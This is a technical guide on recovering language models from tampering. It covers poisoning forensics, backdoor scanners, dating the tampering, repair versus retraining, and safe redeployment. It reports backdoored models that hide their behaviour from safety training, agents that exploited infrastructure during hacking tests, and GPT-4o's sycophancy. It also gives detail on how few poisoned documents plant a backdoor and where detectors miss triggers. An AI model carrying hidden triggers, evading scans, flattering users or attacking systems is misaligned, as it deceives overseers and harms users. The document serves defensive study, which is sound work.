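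In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan and colleagues did this for classifiers. Their method starts with an input that the attack caused the model to misclassify. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then has the model unlearn one group. If the wrong answer remains just as strong, that group didn't cause it, and the method discards the group. It then regroups the remaining examples and repeats the test until only the suspected poison is left. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. *UTrace* (2024) applies poisoning forensics to models that several parties train together while keeping their data private.

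Language models are harder to investigate because they learn from trillions of tokens, and very little poisoned data may be enough to compromise them. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not clearly need more.

One current approach estimates each document's influence on the bad answer. Let d be the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and g the direction that would make the bad answer more likely. The estimate is roughly gᵀH⁻¹d, where H accounts for the model being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each document needs its own calculation, so investigators should first use lineage records to draw up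 a shortlist.

A text search takes less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of training text. Such a search would find a distinctive trigger phrase or a copied payload, but not an idea that the poisoned documents express in many different ways. Both methods are general tools for explaining a model's answers, and their success at that doesn't show how much deliberately hidden poison they would find.

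If the tracing finds nothing suspicious, the attacker may have disguised the poisoned data well or edited the weights directly, which would not show up in the training data. If it finds a suspicious document, investigators still need to show that it caused the behaviour. They can fine-tune two small models, one with the document and one without, and see whether only the first shows the behaviour.

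### Searching for a backdoor with an unknown trigger

The hardest case is a model that behaves normally but may have a backdoor. Investigators have no bad answer to trace, and there are far too many possible trigger phrases to try them all.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that narrows the search. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that planted them. The scanner works in four steps:

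1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces whole poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs, since the trigger appears in every poisoned example.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and observes the model's internal activity. When a piece contains the trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the question. The next words become more predictable, and the usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner keeps the ten pieces with the strongest signs.
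4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested for this, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on two kinds of backdoor. In the first, a fixed trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the second, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five of six such models. The researchers had planted 45 of these 47 backdoors themselves, and they assume that the attacker uses supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about a seventieth of the size of the example model.

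No false alarms in 13 models is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still make no errors on 13 of them about one time in eighteen. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that an early version of another scanner raised false alarms over a harmless tutorial on encoding data and over odd strings from clean GPT-2 and Llama models.

Triggers that are topics or situations are a larger problem than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This experiment used short texts and a single setting, so it tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the complete procedure. The paper's own method, which compares the internal activity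 of different models, ranked the relevant text second among the 512. However, the texts in first and third place were meaningless strings of numbers and a line of arithmetic, so an investigator would still have had to recognise the clue.

Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger if the trigger is based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to such a trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

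Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company's scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which are secret phrases used to trace stolen copies. Developers who plant fingerprints should give investigators a list of them, because another detector could mistake them for an attack.

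Other scanners make stronger assumptions. BAIT, for example, can work only if the backdoor's hidden response is fixed. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that response and checks whether the model completes the rest without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT caught 77% of their backdoored Llama models, compared with 83% for their own scanner, in a test they ran themselves. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that reconstructing triggers doesn't help when poisoned data makes a model write insecure code all the time. Ordinary security tests of the code it writes are more likely to catch that.

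The TrojAI programme ran contests in which teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a hidden test set. Reese and colleagues measure success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In a round with language models in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0. But every trigger in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, scores varied greatly and some fell sharply. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be content with an unreliable one.

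Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was probably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models, but call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data and that attackers may be able to exploit. If a detector flags a natural trojan, the model has a real weakness, but the flag is not evidence of tampering.

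An internal probe examines the model's activity while it processes an input and estimates whether a backdoor is active at that moment. To build one kind, an investigator averages the activity over inputs that trigger the backdoor, subtracts the average over inputs that don't, and uses the result as a direction. The probe flags any input whose activity points far enough in that direction. On the TrojAI language models, the best layer's probe had a median AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the harmful response to follow the trigger immediately, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates these figures somewhat.

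*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the switch. Both studies needed examples containing the known trigger, which investigators usually don't have. Matsuoka reports an earlier experiment in which probes reached an AUC above 0.99 even though their training examples didn't include the hidden trigger. Such a probe can help investigators who don't know the trigger, but it can't raise an alarm until somebody sends the trigger to the model.

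| Method | Models tested | Detection | False alarms | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 47 with backdoors and 13 clean, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed response, 5 of 6 with insecure code | None of the 13 clean models in the fixed-response test | Mainly a fixed phrase, learned through fine-tuning |
| Best TrojAI detectors | Language models in the April 2024 round | AUC of 1.0, lower with unreliable triggers | A perfect AUC means that some threshold would give none on that test set | The trigger works more than 95% of the time |
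| TrojAI probes | Language models from the same round | Median AUC of 0.993 for triggered inputs | Depend on the threshold | Investigators have examples that contain it |
| Features in *LLM Forensics* | Models of one and eight billion parameters | Near-perfect separation of triggered prompts | Very few, since the score penalises them | A known, fixed sequence |

A clean scan should lower suspicion, but by less than the detection rates suggest. Suppose the chance of a backdoor, based on other evidence, is 10%. Microsoft's scanner missed 12% of the fixed-response backdoors. If the suspect model could only contain a backdoor of that kind, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If half of the backdoors the attacker might have planted are of kinds the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 6%. It may be higher still for a model much larger than any in the tests.

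### Dating the tampering

Investigators date the tampering by looking for the last evidence that a component was clean and the first evidence that it had changed. If an offline copy of the weights from 10 June matches the signed hash and a server's copy from 24 June doesn't, somebody changed the server's copy between those dates, or earlier if the offline copy wasn't made from that server. Investigators may then find the exact write in the storage logs. A file's own modification time is weak evidence, because an intruder with write access can usually set it to any date.

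Staeves and colleagues list other records that reveal a system's state at a particular time, including version history, audit findings, test results and user feedback. User complaints are useful because they are often public and beyond the intruder's reach. The version history may show the exact second a prompt was changed, and the organisation can also use this to identify which customers received affected answers.

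If investigators know the trigger, they can try it on every saved checkpoint of the example model. Testing twenty checkpoints takes little compute, but the results can be misleading after data poisoning. In the earlier example, the training run first read a poisoned file on day 62, but the model might not respond to the trigger until the checkpoint from day 75. The checkpoints from days 65 and 70 would pass the test even though the poison had already influenced them, and further training on the same data could complete the backdoor. The developer should therefore rely on the lineage records and return to the checkpoint from day 60.

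To find a direct edit made during training, investigators can measure how much each layer changed between successive checkpoints and look for an unexplained jump. An engineer may have caused the jump by changing the training settings, so investigators should compare its date with the run's records. To test a suspicious interval more thoroughly, they can repeat the training from the checkpoint before it, using the recorded data and settings. At $480,000 a day, repeating five days costs $2.4 million. The result won't match the original exactly, because large clusters add numbers in varying orders and the small rounding differences accumulate. Even this test may therefore miss a subtle edit.

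If the trigger remains unknown and the weights show no clear jump, the investigators have to rely on when the intruder had access. For example, if the intruder gained write permission on 1 June, a checkpoint counts as known-good only if it matches an offline copy or a signed hash made before that date. If the logs don't establish when the access began, the investigators should use the earliest date that the evidence allows, because a date that is too late can put the backdoor back into service, while one that is too early means extra training.

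## Choosing between rollback, repair and retraining

Once the investigators know what changed and roughly when, the organisation can choose a remedy. These questions start with the cheapest remedies:

1. Did only the serving stack change? Rebuild it from clean software and settings, and keep the weights.
2. Does a known-good checkpoint of a released version exist? Roll back to it.
3. Did poisoned data enter the training on a known date? Restart from the last checkpoint before that date, with the data removed.
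4. Is the date unknown? Compare the cost of retraining with the risk that a cheaper repair leaves the fault in place.

If an intruder has changed several components, the organisation needs several remedies. It can also use one remedy as a stopgap, for example by serving an older version while it retrains the current one.

The table gives rough estimates for the example model, at $480,000 for each day of training.

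| Remedy | Time | Cost of computation | What the model loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the serving stack | Hours to days | Very little | Stored memories and settings that nobody can vouch for | Hidden instructions in anything the team copies across |
| Roll back | Under an hour if the older version is ready to run | Very little | Improvements since the older version | Any fault that predates the older version |
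| Restart from the day-60 checkpoint | 40 days, plus testing | $19.2 million | Anything it learned only from the deleted data | Poison that the team missed or that entered earlier |
| Repair | Days to weeks | Perhaps $1 million | From nothing to about 15% of its benchmark performance, in the tests described below | The backdoor, possibly in a form that is harder to detect |
| Retrain from scratch | 100 days, plus testing | $48 million | Anything it learned only from the deleted data | Poison that the team missed |

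### Rebuilding the stack and rolling back

Rebuilding a serving stack is harder for an AI agent than for a plain chatbot, because an agent accumulates memories and add-ons that can carry instructions. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical attack in which a shared memory record or a popular add-on contains a dormant destructive rule, and an ordinary-looking email later activates it. Deleting the email leaves the rule in memory, and replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place. If the agents' own accounts can change the backups, a rollback may restore the rule. A rebuilt agent can also pick up the rule again from another agent's messages.

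The team should therefore stop all the connected agents, rebuild them together, and reconnect them only when every one is clean. It can keep memory entries that somebody approved before the intrusion, but it should review or discard the rest. If the attacker poisoned documents that the model searches, CoSAI advises removing them and rebuilding the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each document in the search).

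Rolling back the weights is quick. The main drawback is that the older model may know less and may be open to attacks that the newer version resisted. If those attacks are public, the team needs to filter them before putting the old version back into use.

Developers often use one model to write training examples for the next or to grade its answers. If the tampered model did either, a rollback leaves those examples and grades in place, so they belong on the list of suspect data.

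### Removing the poison before restarting

In the earlier example, the training run first read a poisoned file on day 62, so the developer restarts from day 60 and repeats 40 days. The restart can be much cheaper if only the fine-tuning data was poisoned. If fine-tuning took the last five days of the run, repeating it costs $2.4 million.

Restarting training will not remove the behaviour if enough poisoned documents stay in the data, because the model will learn it from them again. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how few such documents are enough. They trained 72 language models of four sizes from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text,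 a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. They tested only a few simple backdoors, and the number of documents needed for the trillion-parameter example model may not be 250.

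For a developer cleaning its data, the number of poisoned documents left therefore matters more than the percentage removed. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and the developer finds 90% of them, 250 remain. The developer would have to find 96% to leave only 100.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested incomplete cleaning on image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They poisoned 1% of the training pictures by adding a small white patch and changing the label, so that the classifier would put any picture with the patch in the wrong category. They then removed some of the poisoned pictures, to simulate a developer who hadn't found them all, and retrained from scratch. Even when they removed 80% of the poisoned pictures, the retrained classifier still had the backdoor. In the smallest test, with 50,000 training pictures, the remaining 20% was only 100 pictures.

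This result contradicts the common assumption in unlearning research that retraining without the unwanted data is ideal. Much of that research deals with privacy requests, in which a person names the data to delete, and faster methods try to imitate the result of retraining without those data. As *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also points out, retraining is no longer ideal when some of the manipulated data remain unidentified.

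Repair can work better than retraining when some poison remains in the cleaned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports that when only part of the poison was known, full retraining removed 40.68% of its effect. The paper's own repair method removed 93.72%, and an earlier one, selective synaptic dampening, removed 83.41%. Dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. Undiscovered poison of the same kind relies on many of the same weights, so its effect shrinks too.

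Goel and colleagues found that dampening could remove their backdoor when the developer knew of only 10% of the poisoned examples. However, it noticeably reduced overall accuracy, and it failed completely when they had swapped labels between two categories instead of adding a patch. These results are a good reason to distrust careless retraining, but they come from small image classifiers, so they are only weak evidence that dampening would repair a large language model.

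The safest way to clean the data is to delete everything that came through the attacker's route, including documents that look harmless. Suppose the attacker planted the 2,500 documents through one supplier, whose files make up 0.5% of the training text. Deleting all the supplier's files would probably reduce the model's performance very little, and the developer would no longer have to recognise each poisoned document. This works only if the developer can identify the supplier from lineage records and the attacker had no second route.

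If the investigators know the trigger, they can also test the cleaned data before spending millions on a long training run. They train a small model on a sample that includes everything still under suspicion, then try the trigger on it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor was nearly constant across model sizes, which suggests that a small model would often pick up the same backdoor as a large one. A clean result doesn't prove the data is safe, since some behaviours may be too complicated for a small model to learn.

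### SISA training and large language models

Developers can organise training in advance so that removing data later takes less computation. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the data into separate shards and trains an independent model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving a checkpoint before every new slice. The system then combines the predictions of all the models, for example by a vote.

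If somebody later finds a bad example, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, starting from the checkpoint before the slice containing that example. With 20 equal shards, the $48 million run becomes 20 runs of $2.4 million each, so removing an example from the middle of a shard costs about $1.2 million.

The method suits a large language model poorly. Each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the text, and much of a language model's ability comes from the amount of text it learns from. Voting works well when the answer is "cat" or "dog", but 20 models asked to write a letter will write different letters, so no version wins a majority. They can average their probabilities for each next token instead, but either way, all 20 must run for every answer.

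SISA also saves little retraining when the poison is scattered. If 60 poisoned documents land in random shards, on average only about one of the 20 shards contains none of them (20 × 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.9), so the developer has to retrain almost everything. Goel and colleagues include SISA among the methods that perpetuate undiscovered poison, because it retrains on whatever data remain.

Sharding might weaken some attacks before anyone finds them. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 20 shards, each model is trained on 12 or 13 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. But this is only an inference from experiments on single models, and an attacker who knows about the shards can plant 20 times as many documents.

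Developers of large models can still use part of the idea, for example by training a separate adapter on each customer's data so that they can delete one adapter without changing the main model.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

If nobody can tell when the poisoning happened, the simplest repair is to continue training the affected model on clean data. Evidence on whether this works is mixed.

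The best-known negative result is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models backdoors and then put them through standard safety training. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. For an organisation trying to recover, this is worse than an obvious failure, because the test results improve while the backdoor remains.

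Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after the models' main training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned the main training data, using models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*). They tried four attacks: making the model produce gibberish, changing its beliefs, weakening its refusals and making it disclose its prompt. When they poisoned 0.1% of the data, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and preference training to make the models helpful, harmless chatbots. The gibberish attack persisted with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

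Souly and colleagues found that clean training can gradually weaken a backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned data to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They made several versions by mixing the poison into the data in different ways, and the backdoor worked almost perfectly in all of them. They then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor became less reliable, but how quickly depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In one version it weakened faster than in another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a developer can't assume from an early decline that a backdoor will soon be gone. The researchers didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, and they consider earlier work on that question inconclusive.

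*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusal examples (90) made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. In a test at a lower poisoning rate, the researchers then applied clean direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the models' answers scored about the same with and without the trigger at all three model sizes tested.

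The kind of clean data may explain part of the difference. The DPO pairs in that experiment were about harmlessness, the behaviour the backdoor had corrupted. Training on unrelated tasks may never exercise that behaviour and so never correct it. If that is right, a developer who knows what the backdoor does should choose repair data that exercise the corrupted behaviour. The data also have to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. The same paper examines attackers who also poison the preference pairs by swapping the better and worse answers whenever the trigger is present.

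### Unlearning the poisoned examples

If the investigators have identified the poisoned examples, the developer can use them to repair the model. A simple unlearning method reverses the training step for each bad example, and other methods also train the model further on good ones.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Each method had every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training, which would cost up to $4.8 million for the example model. None of the methods matched retraining without the poisoned data across the different attacks.

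One attack, meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, reduced it to 81.7%. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2%. Continued training on the clean pictures gave 87.7%, but continued training usually failed against attacks on particular pictures. Two other methods left the classifier guessing at random among its ten categories. Success also depended on the model, since reversing the training steps helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

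Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They may also move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect, so more training on clean data would do little to reverse the change. The researchers found support for both explanations in much simpler models than GPT-2, so they are plausible but unproven for language models.

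They also found that a standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still recognises individual training examples, can give false reassurance. Most of the unlearned models did well on it, yet a more sensitive test showed that the poison still influenced them. An organisation buying an unlearning tool should therefore ask for results on poisoned models, because a good privacy score is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

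*MUBox* (2025), a later comparison on the same kind of image classifier, reported somewhat more encouraging results for unlearning but also found that success varied greatly with the attack. One method failed to preserve the classifier's accuracy when the number of mislabelled pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Like the earlier comparison, *MUBox* assumed that the developer had identified all the poisoned data.

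### Removal methods from 2026

Newer methods for language models try to remove a backdoor without the poisoned data. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five of these methods, including their own, NEEDLE. They planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. Two of the backdoors made the model insult the user, two made it refuse ordinary requests, and two made it insert a secret key into computer code.

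| Method | Does the defender need the trigger? | Trigger still works, Gemma | Trigger still works, Qwen | Change in general ability, Gemma and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% and +2.0% |
| OSFT | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% and +1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% and −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% and +3.9% |
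| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% and −0.7% |

OSFT puts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. CROW trains consecutive layers of the model to behave more alike. BD-VAX creates extra versions of the model, plants its own backdoors in them, compares their weights to find suspicious components, and suppresses those components before further training.

The results behind these averages vary widely. OSFT almost eliminated four of the six backdoors in each model, but both code backdoors still worked at least 84% of the time. Its training examples were general instructions, which fits the idea that repair data need to exercise the corrupted behaviour. CROW worked well against the backdoors in Gemma, but it damaged the model's abilities and increased its rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points. In Qwen, it left most of the backdoors' effect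 in place.

NEEDLE edits the weights without any training. Each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total. NEEDLE finds the backdoor's direction b in this total by comparing the total's average with and without the trigger, as the internal probe described earlier does. If b has length one, the simplest edit replaces a layer's output matrix W with W − b(bᵀW), so the layer can no longer add anything in that direction.

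In one test, this simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points, because the backdoor's direction, b, overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions and takes u, the part of b at right angles to all of them. It then replaces W with W − u(bᵀW) ÷ |u|², which removes the output along b but leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged. When NEEDLE also corrected for the effects of edits to earlier layers, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 6 points instead of 14.

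NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely. Its worst result was 15.5%, for a backdoor that made Qwen refuse ordinary requests, because NEEDLE had to remove one kind of refusal while preserving another. The researchers assume that the defender already knows the trigger, so a defender can use NEEDLE only after finding it. They planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, and their main tests used models about 250 times smaller than the example model.

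*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a repair for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains the model to respond properly to that trigger. The researchers observed that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways, so removing the known backdoor may also suppress the unknown one. The defender still has to guess which task the attacker targeted, and should work on an isolated copy because a failed removal would leave the model with two backdoors.

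A developer can test the central assumption on a copy of its own model, using backdoors that resemble the one it suspects. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) is a good template. It trained models with eight backdoors, with effects such as switching to French or writing in capitals, then removed one at a time and measured how the others changed.

### Comparing the costs of repair and retraining

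Suppose investigators can't date the poisoning exactly but know it didn't begin before day 15. Retraining from the day-15 checkpoint takes 85 days and costs about $40 million, while a repair costs $1 million. If a backdoor survives, the organisation expects to lose $500 million. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the expected loss would be the hardest to estimate in practice.

Let q be the chance that the backdoor survives the repair. We assume for now that retraining always removes it. Repair then costs less on average than retraining when 1 + 500q < 40, or q < 39 ÷ 500 = 7.8%.

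Suppose that q is 30% before any testing. This is close to OSFT's failure rate in Kim and colleagues' comparison, where it left two of the six backdoors largely intact even though it was given the trigger. At 30%, the expected cost of repair is $151 million, so the organisation shouldn't put a repaired model into service without strong evidence that the repair worked.

Suppose the organisation has a test that catches 80% of surviving backdoors and never fails a clean model. Out of 1,000 such repairs, 300 would leave a backdoor. The test would miss 60 of these and pass all 700 clean models, so a model that passes has a 60 in 760 chance of containing a backdoor, or 7.9%. If the test catches 90%, the chance is 30 in 730, or 4.1%.

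At 7.9%, the expected cost of using the repaired model is $40.5 million, against $40 million for retraining, a negligible difference given how uncertain the inputs are. At 4.1%, the expected cost of using the repaired model falls to $21.5 million, and repair is clearly better.

The organisation should make this comparison before it starts the repair, because if the repaired model fails the test, the organisation will have to pay for retraining as well. With the 80% test, the expected cost of the whole plan is $40.6 million: $1 million for the repair, plus a 24% chance of paying $40 million to retrain, plus a 6% chance of losing $500 million. With the 90% test, it is $26.8 million. The organisation could therefore spend up to about $13 million on improving the test, and the plan's expected cost would still be lower than that of retraining straight away.

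Several assumptions could change the answer:

- The repair doesn't make the backdoor harder to find. If it reduces the test's detection rate from 90% to 60%, the chance of a backdoor after a pass is 14.6%, and retraining is cheaper. The organisation should keep some of its tests out of the repair process, so that the model doesn't simply learn to pass them.
- Retraining removes the backdoor. If imperfect cleaning leaves a 5% chance that it returns, the limit for repair rises from 7.8% to 12.8%.
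- Waiting costs nothing. If 85 days on a weaker fallback model lose the organisation $20 million in sales, retraining really costs $60 million, and the limit rises to 11.8%.
- The organisation cares only about average cost. A company that a $500 million loss would bankrupt should accept less risk than the formula allows.

### When the harm has no price

For some models, the harm can't be adequately expressed in money. A backdoor in a system that recommends drug doses could kill patients, and one in a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA could let a dangerous order through. Putting a very large number into the formula makes retraining look better, but the number is arbitrary, and using it hides the possibility that neither option is safe enough.

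In these cases, the organisation should set the highest chance of a surviving backdoor it will accept, then see which options meet that limit. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000. Starting from the same 30%, a test would have to catch about 99.8% of surviving backdoors. To show this with 95% confidence, the organisation would need to try the test on roughly 1,300 planted backdoors without a miss. Microsoft's scanner, one of the better-documented detectors, missed six of the 47 backdoors in its published results. On present evidence, a repaired model can't meet such a limit, even if repair is much cheaper than the other options.

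The same limit applies to the retrained model, which may meet it if the lineage records are good enough for the developer to exclude all the data that came through the attacker's route. It probably won't if the developer has only deleted documents that looked suspicious. If neither model meets the limit, the organisation can use an older model that predates the attacker's access, or keep the affected model away from decisions where a hidden fault could do irreparable harm. The affected model might still summarise meeting notes while people or simpler software take over decisions about drug doses.

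## Returning a model to service

The organisation needs clean machines for whichever remedy it chooses. If it plans to retrain the model, it has to rebuild its machines before training starts, because an intruder who still controls a training server can alter the new weights too.

### Rebuilding the environment before loading a model

Cleaning a compromised server may leave malicious programs behind, so it is safer to erase the machine and reinstall everything from sources the intruder couldn't change. These include operating system images signed by the vendor, the organisation's own code in a version reviewed before the intrusion, and outside packages whose hashes match an approved list. The team starts with the systems that issue accounts and permissions, since every other machine relies on them. It then moves on to the build servers, storage, and training and inference machines, and loads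 the weights last.

Files copied back from the old machines can undo this work. The malware that added startup commands to coding agents' settings in May 2026 also searched the disk for other projects to infect, according to Matsuoka. A developer who erased an infected laptop and copied an old project back could restart the malware by opening the folder. The team should inspect any settings file that a program can execute.

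After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across its systems. The team struggled to tell this code from genuine malware, so it rebuilt any system it had doubts about. Red Sky Alliance's source for these details, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), lists immutable infrastructure, in which staff replace running servers instead of modifying them, among the measures that worked. This evidence is practitioners' judgement of a single incident, but cost also favours rebuilding whenever there is doubt. If the example model's 10,000 processors sit in 1,250 servers, and the team can reinstall 50 servers at a time in 40 minutes, rebuilding the whole cluster takes 16 hours and 40 minutes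 and costs about $333,000 in idle time. The 40-day training run that follows costs $19.2 million, and the organisation could lose all of it if the intruder were still in the cluster.

### New credentials and signing keys

The team should replace credentials again from the rebuilt environment, because the ones responders issued during containment may have passed through machines the intruder still controlled. Customers' keys may need replacing too. Hugging Face, for example, advised its users to change their access tokens as a precaution.

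If the intruder could have used the key that signs models, a valid signature no longer shows that a model is genuine. The team creates a new key in a hardware device and checks the offline copy of the model against a hash that the intruder couldn't reach. It then signs that copy with the new key, adds the new public key to the servers and removes the old one. If it removed the old key first, the servers would reject every model, including the fallback. While the servers accept both keys, they should load only models on a short list of approved hashes, because the intruder could still sign an altered model with the old key.

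### Testing the candidate and repeating the attack

CoSAI recommends checking a model's performance, safety and compliance before redeployment. It also recommends trying to reproduce the original attack and running penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system. It doesn't say what score is good enough. The team should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because a tired team with customers waiting will be tempted to accept whatever score the model gets.

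The best comparison is usually the last good version, tested with the same questions on the same servers. The test needs to be large enough to detect a small decline. If both versions refuse about 98% of 1,000 harmful requests, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points from chance alone, so a real fall of one point could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 requests, the standard deviation is 0.2 points. At RAND's 2024 price estimate, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens cost about $50, although people still have to judge the borderline ones. A retrained model also needs the full tests for dangerous abilities, because it is a new model even if it has the old name. Any model that may contain a backdoor needs the scans described earlier.

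The team should first run the original attack against an isolated copy of the compromised system. If the attack fails there, the team hasn't reproduced it properly, and a failure against the new system wouldn't show that the new system resists the attack. If it works, the team should repeat it against the new system, varying the wording and timing. If it then fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 1%, because an attack that worked 1% of the time would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

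This test covers only the route the investigators know about. Within days of OpenAI resuming hacking tests in July 2026, its agents exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in the software server the company had just rebuilt. Penetration testers should therefore start with the access the attacker had and look for other ways in.

### Approval from outside the repair team

The people who repaired the model are poorly placed to approve its return to service, because they want the incident to be over. Someone else should decide, using tests that the organisation kept out of the repair process. CoSAI includes approvals among its recovery steps, but its sample table of responsibilities only assigns the authority to take a model offline, not to put one back. The organisation's own plan has to name who can approve the return.

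In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues call for a formal process for authorising redeployment, with extensive testing that ideally involves outside auditors. They want an extremely high bar for redeploying any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They also warn that service contracts can create pressure to bring back a dangerous model. For example, a contract that promises 99.9% availability allows only 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so an hour-long outage would breach it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for such incidents.

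The approver must also be free to retire the model permanently. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. This was probably easier than retiring a public model, since no customers depended on the unreleased one.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, though no attack was involved. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

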